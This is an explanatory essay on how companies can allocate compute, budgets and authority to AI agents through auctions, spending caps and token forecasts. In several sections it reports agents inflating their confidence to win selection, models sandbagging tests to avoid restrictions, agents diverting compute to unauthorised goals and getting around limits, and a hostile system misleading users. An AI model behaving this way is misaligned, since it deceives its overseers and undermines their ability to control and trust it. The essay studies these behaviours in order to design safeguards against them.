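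The same market had solved 29 tasks in its first run, so chance alone can change the result by six tasks, more than the router's lead of four. The test can't show that central assignment is better, but it provides no evidence that bidding helps with these models. The market did worse in its second run mainly because Gemini bid aggressively, won a lot of work and did much of it badly.

Bidding also uses compute. The market used 5.8 million tokens, a third more than GPT-5.2 alone, partly because several models had to read each task before work on it began. Per solved task, the difference was about 10%.

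*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports the opposite result. Groups of agents that bid for successive steps of a task succeeded more often than centrally directed groups under three different auction rules. The agents filled similar roles but differed in cost, prompts and working methods, conditions in which an auction should help most. Whether bidding beats a competent coordinator probably depends on how much the agents differ and how well the coordinator knows them.

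### Taking the estimate away from the bidder

If agents misjudge themselves, someone else can do the judging. Several recent designs keep the auction but correct or replace the agent's own estimate:

- *Agora* (2026) corrects the agent's stated confidence first and then subtracts a weighted cost, which covers both money and delay. The highest result wins.
- In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality, and the auction runs on those predictions.
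- Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, have each agent submit a plan. A jury of all the agents, including the bidder, scores the plan's value, and longer plans count as more expensive.

These corrections should help, but they weaken Hayek's original argument for markets, which depends on bidders knowing something a central planner doesn't. A platform that can predict every agent's cost and quality already has most of the information it needs to assign the work itself.

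Fradkin and Krishnan expect buyers to combine bids with track records. An agent would name its price, and the buyer would adjust it for how accurate the agent's past forecasts were, how it performed on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker accepted its work. This is sensible for a company that runs its own agents, since it already has the records. Private knowledge matters more when the agents belong to outsiders, who may use tools and data that the buyer can't see.

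### Padded requests

The agents described so far were only mistaken, but the manager who padded her $50,000 forecast to $65,000 did so on purpose. Such padding gets worse when resources are scarce, and a team that loses whatever it doesn't use has a strong reason to keep otherwise idle machines busy.

Prices discourage teams from holding chips they don't need. At Google, a team that does so spends credits it could have saved for a deadline next month. The market can also recall chips within minutes, so other units can use production teams' reserve capacity and new chips that their owners aren't ready to use. Over ten weeks, these two sources added at least 25% to the market's supply.

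But credits only move padding up a level, because a team can now exaggerate its importance when it asks an administrator for credits. Google guards against this between business units by fixing each unit's total purchasing power, so a unit that hands out twice as many credits halves the value of each one. Within a unit, someone still has to judge which teams deserve more.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents also pad their requests, using 200 web-search questions. Six agents each offered an answer with a stated confidence, and a coordinator used the two most confident. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on small Qwen3 models. The researchers kept each agent's answer, evidence and original confidence fixed, then asked the agent to state its confidence again. They asked neutrally in one condition and, in another,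 told the agent that it would benefit from being selected.

When agents were selected by their stated confidence, they raised it by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the neutral condition. Of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8% did so. Their answers had not changed. Because the agents were told about the benefit, the experiment doesn't show that they would inflate their requests unprompted. But a company that writes "your team's performance depends on winning tasks" in a prompt gives agents much the same information.

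### Why a penalty fails near the cutoff

The obvious remedy is to score agents on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, which they calculated as 1 minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If only accuracy counts, an agent does best by stating its true belief. Overstating that belief by d lowers its weighted score by ηd² on average, where η is the weight the company gives to accuracy.

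Selecting the agent that states the highest probability undermines the incentive to report honestly. Suppose there is one place, agent A believes it has a 0.70 chance of being right, and agent B has stated 0.72. If A states 0.73, it takes the place. With η = 1, the expected penalty for exaggerating by 0.03 is 0.0009, far less than the benefit of selection if that is b = 0.10. Even a penalty 100 times as heavy would be only 0.09, so A would still gain by lying.

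An agent gains by lying whenever b > ηd². It gets the full benefit b as soon as it crosses the cutoff, while the penalty ηd² shrinks with the square of its distance d from the cutoff. However large η is, some agent will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying. In the experiment, adding the score reduced the average exaggeration from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed.

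### How to restore truthful reports

Zhou and colleagues combine the score with three other measures.

**Compensation.** The platform deducts the value of being selected from the agent's payoff. A gains 0.10 from the place and loses 0.10 in compensation, so its payoff depends only on its accuracy score, and honesty is again the best policy. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier showed in 2011 that this is enough in theory. But A loses only 0.0009 by lying, and an agent that calculates carelessly might not notice.

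**A charge for displacing others.** If A takes the place, it is charged the 0.72 points B would have contributed and earns 1 point if its own answer is right. Its expected earnings are 0.70, so it loses 0.02 on average, in addition to the accuracy penalty. An agent with a true 0.80 chance of being right would gain 0.08 on average and should take the place.

To find out whether answers were right, the platform audits a random sample, including answers it didn't select. It then scales up the results, so if it audits 30% of answers, each audited one counts about 3.3 times.

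The displacement charge also protects against mistakes in the compensation. If selection is worth 0.11 and the platform deducts only 0.10, the leftover 0.01 outweighs a penalty of 0.0009 but not one of 0.0209. In controlled simulations where the platform misjudged the benefit by 5%, its choices exactly matched those that honest reports would have produced in 46.5% of cases with the charge and about 15% without it. Neither figure is reassuring, since a company will rarely know what selection is worth to within 5%.

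For the test with real models, each agent got a calculator that showed the expected payoff of every report it could make.

| Payoff rule | Average gap between stated and original confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Score and compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Score, compensation and displacement charge | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The calculator made agents more honest under the better rules and apparently less honest under the bad one, where 75.3% crossed instead of 51.6%. A more capable agent may therefore exploit a badly designed auction more thoroughly, although the agents could also see their rivals' reports this time. The full scheme also wasn't best on every measure. The coordinator made the same choice as under honest reports 92.5% of the time with compensation and the score alone, and 85.5% of the time when it added the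 displacement charge.

The proof of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, don't collude, and gain nothing from being selected that the platform can't see and deduct. It also takes the agents' answers as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes a more persuasive answer to win a place. Rare audits also make payoffs less predictable, which is a risk for any agent that has to fund itself from its earnings. When the platform audited only 10% of answers, payoffs varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full audits. Most importantly, an agent can honestly report a belief that is wrong, as Gemini may have done with its 93%.

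### When everyone asks at once

Without prices, agents that share a limited supply can overload it even if none of them is greedy. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a shared resource. The agents couldn't communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. With four agents and room for two, requests exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, requests would have exceeded capacity in only 31.25% of rounds.

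Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar models drawing similar conclusions from the same history. If the last two rounds were quiet, they all decide to go. Instructions also mattered a great deal. In groups of three with room for one, agents told to be cautious caused an overload in 25% of rounds, and those told to be optimistic did so in 89%. The comparison with coin flips is more convincing than the finding that abler models do worse, which is weak because the larger and smaller models also differed in other settings and because models such as GPT-4 Turbo are now old.

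A market like Google's can't overload in this way, because a bid is only a claim on a share and the shares always add up to the supply. If similar agents all want more at once, the price jumps instead. That is safer but still disruptive, since a sudden price increase can push out half-finished jobs. Google's market therefore accepts a bid only if the team could afford to keep paying it for two hours.

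### Prices down an organisation chart

In most companies, some machines belong to the whole company, some to a division and some to a single team, and many jobs can run on more than one type. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) extends the market to this case. Each level sets prices for the level below and passes on all the credits it collects, so middle managers can't profit as traders. A job that can run anywhere pays the price of the cheapest region.

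In the simpler version that Google runs, a division that owns 60 chips and buys 40 more from the shared pool at 1 credit each has to recover 40 credits from its teams. It charges them 0.4 credits a chip for all 100. The teams benefit from the chips the division already owns, but their price still rises when the shared pool gets crowded.

Deng and colleagues prove that a set of prices exists that balances every level at once, and that each team's allocation is the same under any such set. Their method for finding these prices converged when run on four datasets from Google's chip market. The same structure could suit agents that start other agents. In Agent Contracts, a parent divides its tokens among its helpers before they begin. With credits, the helpers could bid for tokens as they work, and the total would still be capped.

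### What simple auctions lose

Zhou and colleagues' scheme is complicated, so a company might prefer a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. But bidders in such an auction bid less than the task is worth to them, hoping for a bigger profit. Suppose one agent could create $10 of value from a task and another $8. If the first bids $6 and the second bids $7, the second wins and $2 of value is lost.

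In the worst case, first-price auctions lose about 37% of the achievable value, or 13.5% if the bidders' values are independent. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that the loss shrinks when several bidders are nearly as good as the best one, because an agent with close rivals risks losing if it bids far below its value. They simulated auctions among 110 language models for more than 30,000 questions, and the loss was about 1%. Sending each type of question to the model with the best average performance on that type lost 10.6%.

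The loss depended on competition. It was 5.1% when one good all-round model faced three weak or specialised ones, but 0.8% when a second all-rounder replaced one of the three. A company can create this competition by entering a decent model of its own in every auction.

These bidders were calculated strategies, not live agents, and the simulation gave each one a good estimate of its own value for every question. The 1% therefore measures the loss from strategic bidding among agents that can assess themselves well, which most of the models in MarketBench could not do. For now, poor self-assessment looks like a bigger obstacle to agent markets than the choice of auction.

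### What to put up for auction

Bidding suits resources such as chips and tokens, which many agents want, any of them can use equally well, and the company can take back. If agents can't borrow credits or buy them elsewhere, the credits they bid with also act as a hard limit, because an agent that has spent its credits can't bid again until it receives more. An agent that wins more work may also earn more credits for the next round, so the company has to decide whether past success should give an agent more influence later.

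Bidding is less suitable for permissions than for compute. An hour on a busy machine should usually go to the agent that gains the most from it. But the size of an agent's bid for payroll access doesn't show what the agent would do with that access, and the highest bidder may be one that should never have it.

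## The case for setting limits by how far an agent's aims may differ

Suppose two AI agents could restock a manufacturer's spare parts. One finds bearings for 5% less than the other but tends to order too many. An auction would probably give that agent the larger budget, because it gets more out of each dollar. Some economists would first ask how far each agent's aims may differ from the company's, and they might well give the same agent the tighter limit. They see skill as a reason to use an agent, but think the amount of money, compute and authority it gets should also depend on how it would use them.

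### Choosing which actions to allow

The idea comes from the economics of delegation, which grew out of work by Bengt Holmström in the late 1970s and 1980s. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied the common case in which the principal can't use payments to align a better-informed agent's interests with its own. A company is in this position with an AI agent. It decides in advance which purchases to allow and lets the agent choose among them, rather than bargaining over each one.

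In the standard example of how much discretion to give an agent, the right amount to spend on parts in a month is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20,000. The agent can work out this amount from the stock list and incoming orders, but the manager can't. Without a limit, the agent always spends somewhat more than it should.

Economists rescale the right amount to spend, θ, to lie between 0 and 1. The agent prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. If the range is $20,000, an agent that prefers to overspend by $2,000 has b = 0.1. If the agent spends a, the company's loss is the squared error, (a − θ)², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

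With full freedom, the agent overspends by b every month, and the loss is b². If the company gives the agent no discretion and fixes spending at $10,000, the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. If b is at most one half, the best rule lets the agent spend any amount up to a cap of 1 − b.

A cap c matters only in months when the agent wants more than c, which happens when θ is above c − b. In those months, the right amount is on average halfway between c − b and 1. The cap is too tight if it is below that average and too loose if it is above, so the best cap is c = 1 − b, where the two are equal. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3.

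| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ($2,000) | $18,000 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 ($5,000) | $15,000 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 ($8,000) | $12,000 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 ($10,000) | $10,000 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The company should therefore give the agent less discretion the more their aims differ. At b = 0.1, the agent spends what it likes in 80% of months, and taking away its discretion would make the loss almost ten times as large. At b = 0.4, the agent spends what it likes in only 20% of months, and the company does only 10% better than if it ignored the agent and spent $10,000 every month. When b is 0.5 or more, the company gains nothing by using the agent's knowledge.

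The cap doesn't prevent everyday overspending. In a month when the right amount to spend is $5,000, the agent with b = 0.1 spends $7,000, far below its limit. Only a cap below $7,000 would reduce that spending, and it would also block purchases the company needs in busier months.

### Are there better rules than a cap?

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule does better on average in this example, even one that decides the amount partly by chance. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, studied a wider set of cases and found that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' aims are close enough.

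A range with gaps can be better than a cap when only a few amounts could be right. Suppose the company needs to spend nothing in quiet months and $20,000 in busy ones, and the agent always wants to spend $6,000 more than that. With a cap of $14,000, it would spend $6,000 in quiet months and $14,000 in busy ones, so it would be wrong every time. If the company allows only $0 or $20,000, the agent chooses $0 in quiet months, because that is closer to the $6,000 it wants, and $20,000 in busy ones. It then spends the right amount every month, although its aims haven't changed.

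Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, compare this to instructions that stop a jury from convicting on a lesser charge as a compromise. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent is a short list of standard order sizes.

### When the company misjudges the bias

A company has to estimate the agent's bias, b, perhaps by comparing a sample of its orders with what an experienced buyer would have ordered. If the company believes that b is 0.1 and sets the cap at $18,000, but b is actually 0.4, the expected loss is 0.1017, which is worse than giving the agent no discretion. The opposite mistake, a cap of $12,000 when b is only 0.1, gives an expected loss of 0.0267, three times the loss under the right cap but still much better than no discretion. In this example, trusting the agent too much adds about 50% more loss, relative to the right cap, than trusting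 it too little.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) derives the best cap for a company that knows only how likely different biases are. The cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², provided this is no lower than any bias the agent might have. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the best cap is about $14,200. Using the average bias of 0.25 would give $15,000, but squaring gives the larger bias more weight. Asking the agent about its aims doesn't help, because an agent with either bias would give whichever answer got it the limit it preferred.

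The average of b² equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so a company can loosen the cap either when training improves the agent's aims or when research makes the company less uncertain about them. Bergemann and colleagues find that each improvement makes the other more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets more discretion, so the company gains more from knowing how the agent will use it.

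They find, counterintuitively, that when the average bias is above about a third, more uncertainty around the same average lowers the expected loss. This holds at least when the bias is as likely to be above the average as below it. The cap restrains the agent if its bias is high, while an agent with a low bias still makes good use of its freedom.

### Letting test results set permissions

A company usually doesn't know an agent's abilities either. It can test the agent, but the agent may fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The agent can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities, though. Bergemann and colleagues ask how a company should set limits when an agent can hide ability but not fake it.

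How limits should be set depends on whether more capable agents have better aims. Suppose a company has either a standard agent, which can handle up to $15,000 of orders a month, or an advanced one, which can handle up to $20,000. The two are equally likely, and a test can tell them apart if the advanced agent tries its best.

| | Agent | Overspends by | Best limit if the company knew the type | Best limit in practice |
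|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent less biased | Standard | $6,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| | Advanced | $2,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Abler agent more biased | Standard | $4,000 | $15,000 | $14,900 |
| | Advanced | $6,000 | $14,000 | $14,900 |

If the more capable agent is less biased, the test works as well as full knowledge, because the advanced agent would lose $4,000 of authority by failing on purpose and the standard agent can't pass. If the more capable agent is more biased, the company would like to give it the lower limit, but the advanced agent could then fail on purpose and get the standard agent's $15,000 limit. The company's best option is to give both agents the same limit, which makes the test useless for setting limits. When bias first rises and then falls with ability, agents in the middle share a limit, and only the most capable agents, which can prove their ability, get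 a higher one.

If a lower score ever brings a higher limit, a capable agent has a reason to underperform. Regulators or companies can check a set of rules for this weakness without knowing the agent's aims. Bergemann and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie the release of their models to tests of dangerous abilities, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also cite experiments in which models did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. It is still uncertain whether more capable models have better aims, so companies that rely on such tests are partly betting that their models try their best.

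Their model has one test and one decision. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to a relationship in which what an agent does today affects what it may do tomorrow. The prospect of more autonomy, tools or compute later then gives the agent a reason to behave well now. This supports widening an agent's authority in stages, although in Tian's model the best limits don't always rise from one stage to the next. The incentive works only if the agent considers later permissions when it makes choices, so an agent with no memory of its last task and no stake in the next may not respond to it.

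### If the agent might be hostile

Overspending by $2,000 is a mild form of misalignment. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI system that either helps or tries to harm a user who can't tell which it is doing. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients. Each correct treatment adds 1 point, and each unnecessary one subtracts 1.

Suppose records show that 40% of patients need treatment. The user gives the system one more fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the user gains 0.4 points per patient. But a hostile system could report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. That is also 40% of all patients, so the user can't detect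 the lie from the records. The user then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 points per patient.

Users can protect themselves by limiting how many cases the system can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the extra fact picks out just 1% of all patients, even a hostile system can cause unnecessary treatment for no more than that 1%. The limit also prevents the system from doing much good. A company could limit a new purchasing agent in the same way, for instance by letting it depart from the usual supplier on only one order in a hundred.

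Limits can also vary with the kind of decision. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal should be willing to hand over every decision only if the agent's values are almost identical to its own. But it can make sense to hand over one kind of decision to a moderately misaligned agent if that agent judges those cases more accurately or can do things the principal can't. For example, an agent that overstocks bearings may still be the best choice for comparing delivery times.

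### Taking risks as the budget runs out

So far b has been fixed, but a limit can itself make an agent's aims diverge from its principal's. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that gains or loses budget with each result and must stop when the budget reaches zero. Any loss beyond that point doesn't count for the agent, but it may fall on the principal.

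In one example, an AI assistant is helping a person whose limited patience serves as the budget. The person has 10 points of patience left, and the assistant has time for one more reply.

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

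The moderate answer is best on average. But the agent can't lose more than its last 10 points, so it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10 and chooses the very detailed answer. It would prefer the moderate one only if it had more than 50 points.

A bigger penalty doesn't help. If the worst result loses 1,000 points instead of 100, the true average of the detailed answer drops to −40.5, but the agent still counts it as 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal has to reward an alternative that can't lead to the bad result. Here, a request for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points. For the spare-parts agent, handing a difficult order to the manager could count as a success.

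The effect also depends on how much time is left. An agent with a small budget and many rounds to go becomes too cautious, because surviving lets it keep earning. If its budget is large enough, it chooses the option with the best average outcome.

A coding agent with a token limit does not fit this model well, because it uses up tokens whether its work is good or bad. The danger is greater for an agent that trades or pays for its compute from its earnings. For the danger to arise, the agent must also know its balance and plan around it. Regular budget messages like those in Ye and Tan's experiment would make this easier. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent knows every probability and calculates perfectly, so real agents may show the effect less clearly.

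### Can competition keep agents in line?

Competition might make tight limits unnecessary, because a company whose agents waste compute will earn less than its rivals. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines how far this works. In the paper, each firm gives compute to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent aims for both a higher profit for the firm and a higher score on the unauthorised task.

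Prices limit how much compute the agents divert. If they all divert compute, less useful AI work gets done, so firms need fewer employees to work alongside it and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful compute more profitable. Because the agents put some weight on profit, this gives them a reason to divert less. If they care only slightly about the unauthorised task, they may not divert anything.

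But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, for instance through shared computer systems. Such a disaster destroys income but not the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, useful work becomes worth less to an agent compared with the unauthorised task, so the agents divert even more.

With one set of numbers, these two forces produce three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of all compute. The firms, the technology and the agents' aims are the same in each, but the agents' expectations differ. When agents expect little diversion, the risk stays low and useful work is worthwhile, but when they expect a lot, they divert a lot themselves. The middle outcome is unstable because small errors in expectations grow.

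These numbers are extreme, however. They imply that a disaster destroying 99% of output has a 14% chance of happening even in the best outcome and a 99% chance in the worst. For more plausible figures, Pinter asked leading AI models, whose central answers gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence, as Pinter acknowledges, partly because the models were estimating how badly systems like themselves would behave.

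An owner loses profit when its agent diverts compute, but it bears only a tiny part of the risk that this adds for everyone else. Owners may therefore install more AI capacity than is good for society, although Pinter constructs a two-industry case in which one industry installs too little.

Owners can also pay to check how their agents use compute. If every firm checks more, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes further useful work less profitable and offsets part of the benefit. Moving some money from new capacity to checking can do better, since it reduces diversion without giving up useful production.

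### What the models assume

The calculations treat an agent's aims as stable. Bergemann and colleagues offer one reading of "preferences" as shorthand for consistent choices, and they don't claim that AI agents have desires. They cite studies in which GPT models often passed economists' tests of consistency and larger models made more consistent choices. But they note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. A company that changes an agent's instructions or switches to a new model should therefore estimate the bias again.

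For a cap to help, the agent's bias must also be in a known direction, such as always toward spending more. A cap doesn't stop an agent from spending the right amount with the wrong supplier.

The models also assume that limits hold. A spending cap works only if the agent has no other way to spend, such as a supplier account with thirty days' credit, and agents have sometimes found ways around restrictions. A manager can also undermine a cap by raising it whenever the agent asks, which in effect gives the agent full freedom. When the agent with b = 0.1 reaches its $18,000 cap, the right amount is between $16,000 and $20,000. The agent would like more in every one of those months, though it should have more in only half of them.

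The standard example assumes that the manager knows how often each amount is right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst month. If the rule has to be fixed, the paper finds almost no case for a limit between full freedom and a single set amount. Full freedom is best up to b = 0.5, with a worst-case loss of b², and above that the company should set the amount at $10,000.

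The company can do better by choosing its rule at random each month. At b = 0.5, any fixed rule can lose 0.25 in the worst month. Suppose the company instead fixes spending at $5,000 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose between $10,000 and $20,000. The worst expected loss falls to 0.1875, because the first option does badly in busy months and the second in quiet ones.

The best rule of this kind always offers a low default amount, forbids the amounts just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose ends vary at random. It reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.167 at b = 0.5, and from 0.16 to about 0.126 at b = 0.4. At b = 0.1 it makes almost no difference. Few managers would want to justify to an auditor a spending limit that is set partly at random.

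For b up to one half, however, an ordinary cap of 1 − b never loses more than b² in any month, even if the company is completely wrong about which months are common. No fixed rule guarantees a smaller maximum loss. To set the cap, the company needs to know only the largest bias the agent could plausibly have. If that is $5,000, a cap of $15,000 keeps spending within $5,000 of the right amount every month.

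## Can an agent's resource use be forecast, and can agents keep to a budget?

Most proposals for allocating compute to AI agents depend on some kind of forecast, but a company has much less to go on when it budgets compute for an agent's next task than when it budgets for parts it has bought for years. A fixed limit requires a good forecast from the start, unless it is only meant to stop runaway agents. Adaptive planners can start with a poor forecast, but their revisions have to improve it. Auctions require agents to know their own costs.

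### How much the same task can cost

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to fix 500 real bugs from open-source software, four times each. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run on the same bug. Typically, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The tasks that used the most tokens also varied most from run to run. A company that sets its limit just above what one trial run used could easily stop the next run of the same task.

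Human estimates of difficulty help only a little in predicting token use. Experts had estimated how long each bug would take a professional developer, and agents tended to use more tokens on bugs with longer estimates, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. An engineering manager who budgets tokens by how hard the work looks will therefore often be wrong.

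When Bai and colleagues ranked a model's four runs on each bug by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in the expensive runs. Between models, those that used more tokens generally solved more bugs, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with relatively few tokens, and Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy.

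A company that cuts off expensive runs would lose some successful ones, because expensive runs succeeded about as often as the others and a run that stops halfway solves nothing. Tokens were more clearly wasted on bugs that no model could solve. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on an average bug of this kind than on one that every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Most of the models apparently couldn't reliably detect when they should stop.

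### Asking the agent

Bai and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting how many tokens they would use to repair code, even after inspecting the code and running tests. Each model had to make its estimate without fixing anything. The best correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those estimates accounted for roughly 15% of the variation (0.39 squared). Most models did worse on input tokens, which make up most of the cost.

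The estimates were also too low for every model, as they were in MarketBench. Random errors partly cancel when a company adds up many tasks, but a consistent underestimate doesn't. The company could correct for it by comparing past estimates with past bills.

Estimates cost money too. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much, but estimates from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may predict their own resource use more accurately.

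### How TokenCast makes a forecast

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a system that learns from the records of finished runs and keeps revising its forecast of resource use while the agent works. It does not ask a language model for the estimate.

It divides a run into stretches of one or more calls to the model. For each stretch, it tracks the number of calls, how much the agent's record grows, and the resources used beyond those needed to reread the starting record once per call.

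Suppose the spare-parts agent makes three calls to read catalogues and then four to compare offers. It starts with a record of 10,000 tokens, and the catalogues add 6,000.

| Stretch | Calls | Record at the start | Rereading that record | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading catalogues | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| Comparing offers | 4 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 |
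| Both together | 7 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 41,000 | 111,000 |

The two extra costs add up to only 17,000, not 41,000. The missing 24,000 comes from the catalogues. Their 6,000 tokens stay in the record, and the agent rereads them in each of the four calls in which it compares offers. In symbols, if stretch A has *n* calls, growth *g* and extra cost *b*, and stretch B follows it, the joined stretch has

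- calls: n_A + n_B
- growth: g_A + g_B
- extra cost: b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

This rule is useful while the agent is still reading catalogues, before the comparison. Once the run is finished, the total is just 39,000 plus 72,000, or 111,000 tokens. If the catalogues add 10,000 tokens instead of 6,000, the comparison will use 16,000 more tokens, even if the agent does exactly the same work. A forecast that treats the stretches separately would miss this increase.

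TokenCast applies the rule in five steps:

1. It predicts the calls, growth and extra cost of the current or next stretch. The clues include the length of the last request, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress.
2. It predicts the rest of the run from the state in which it expects that stretch to end, and joins the two.
3. It also predicts the remaining total directly, as a single number.
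4. A further model, trained on the errors of earlier forecasts, corrects the joined forecast by comparing it with the direct one.
5. After each call, it adds the tokens already used to a new forecast of the remainder.

In tests with GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the direct prediction was more accurate than the joining rule's before the agent started, but less accurate during the run. Combining the two predictions gave the best forecast at both points.

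### Before the task and during it

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, which covered coding, web-style searches, exam questions and questions about long documents. They compared TokenCast with four other methods, including the agents' own estimates. Before a task began, TokenCast's average error was 2.2% larger than the strongest rival's. Once the task was under way, its error in forecasting the rest of the task was 27.8% smaller. This comparison is demanding because the strongest rival could be a different method for each model and type of task.

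The paper's headline figure, a 14.5% smaller error on average, also includes forecasts of single calls. Those matter little for budgeting. For GPT-5.4's coding tasks, which used 475,600 tokens on average, the errors for the whole task were:

| Average error in tokens | Before the task | During the task |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Strongest rival | 152,000 | 115,000 |
| Median of past tasks | 179,000 | 130,000 |

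TokenCast's forecasts made before a task began had about 20% less error than using the median of past tasks as the forecast. The most accurate alternative at that stage was GPT-5.4's own estimate, made after inspecting the code, so agents' estimates contain some information about their resource use that the median misses.

The error shrinks during the task partly because there is less left to forecast. It was 30% of average use before the start and 28% of the average amount remaining during the run. Even so, the forecasts improved relative to using the median, whose error rose from 38% to 45%.

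An agent's resource use is much easier to forecast for some types of task than for others. TokenCast's forecasts for GPT-5.4, made before the task started, had an average error of 4% of average use for questions about long documents and 64% for search questions. A document's length largely determines how much each call will use, whereas one search can lead to another.

A budget also needs a range. TokenCast's ranges were meant to contain the actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges it gave before a run started did so 82% of the time, although they averaged 752,500 tokens wide, more than GPT-5.4 used on an average coding task. The ranges it gave during the run were half as wide and contained the actual use 91% of the time. The agents' own 90% ranges, given before they started, contained it only 53% of the time, so an agent asked for its worst case will often name a figure that is too low.

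### Two runs and their forecasts

In one of GPT-5.4's coding runs, for example, TokenCast first forecast that the run would use 195,000 tokens. After the fourteenth call, a check failed because of an unrelated incompatibility, and TokenCast raised its forecast to 282,000. The agent found a workaround, the checks passed, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run used 243,000 tokens in total, more than a third of them after the checks had passed, while the agent reviewed its change and prepared it for submission.

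In another run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document. It worked out its answer in the first call, after about 131,000 tokens, but couldn't save it because a file with that name already existed. The agent inspected the file, replaced it and checked the result, and each of these calls reread a record of about 130,000 tokens. The run took 787,000 tokens, five sixths of them after the agent had its answer. TokenCast forecast 526,000 tokens before the file error, which nobody could have predicted from the question alone, and raised its forecast to 835,000 as soon as the error appeared.

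### Stopping runs that won't fit

A good forecast could save money by stopping an agent that would run out of budget anyway. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 coding runs. Under a fixed budget, each run continued until it reached the limit. TokenCast's controller stopped a run as soon as the tokens already used plus those it was forecast to still need exceeded the limit. At each of seven budgets, the same share of runs finished under both methods, and the controller used 21.3% fewer tokens on average.

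The saving was largest when the budget was too small for most of the work:

| Budget per run | Runs that finished | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 60% | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 90% | 7.8% |

Few companies would choose a budget that stops 70% of their runs, so the saving of about 8% is more realistic. At the average price Ramp's customers paid in September, that saving is worth about 1.5 cents a run. The replay counted runs that finished, whether or not they fixed the bug, and GPT-5.4 fixed only about four in ten. The agents could not react to the controller because all the runs were recordings.

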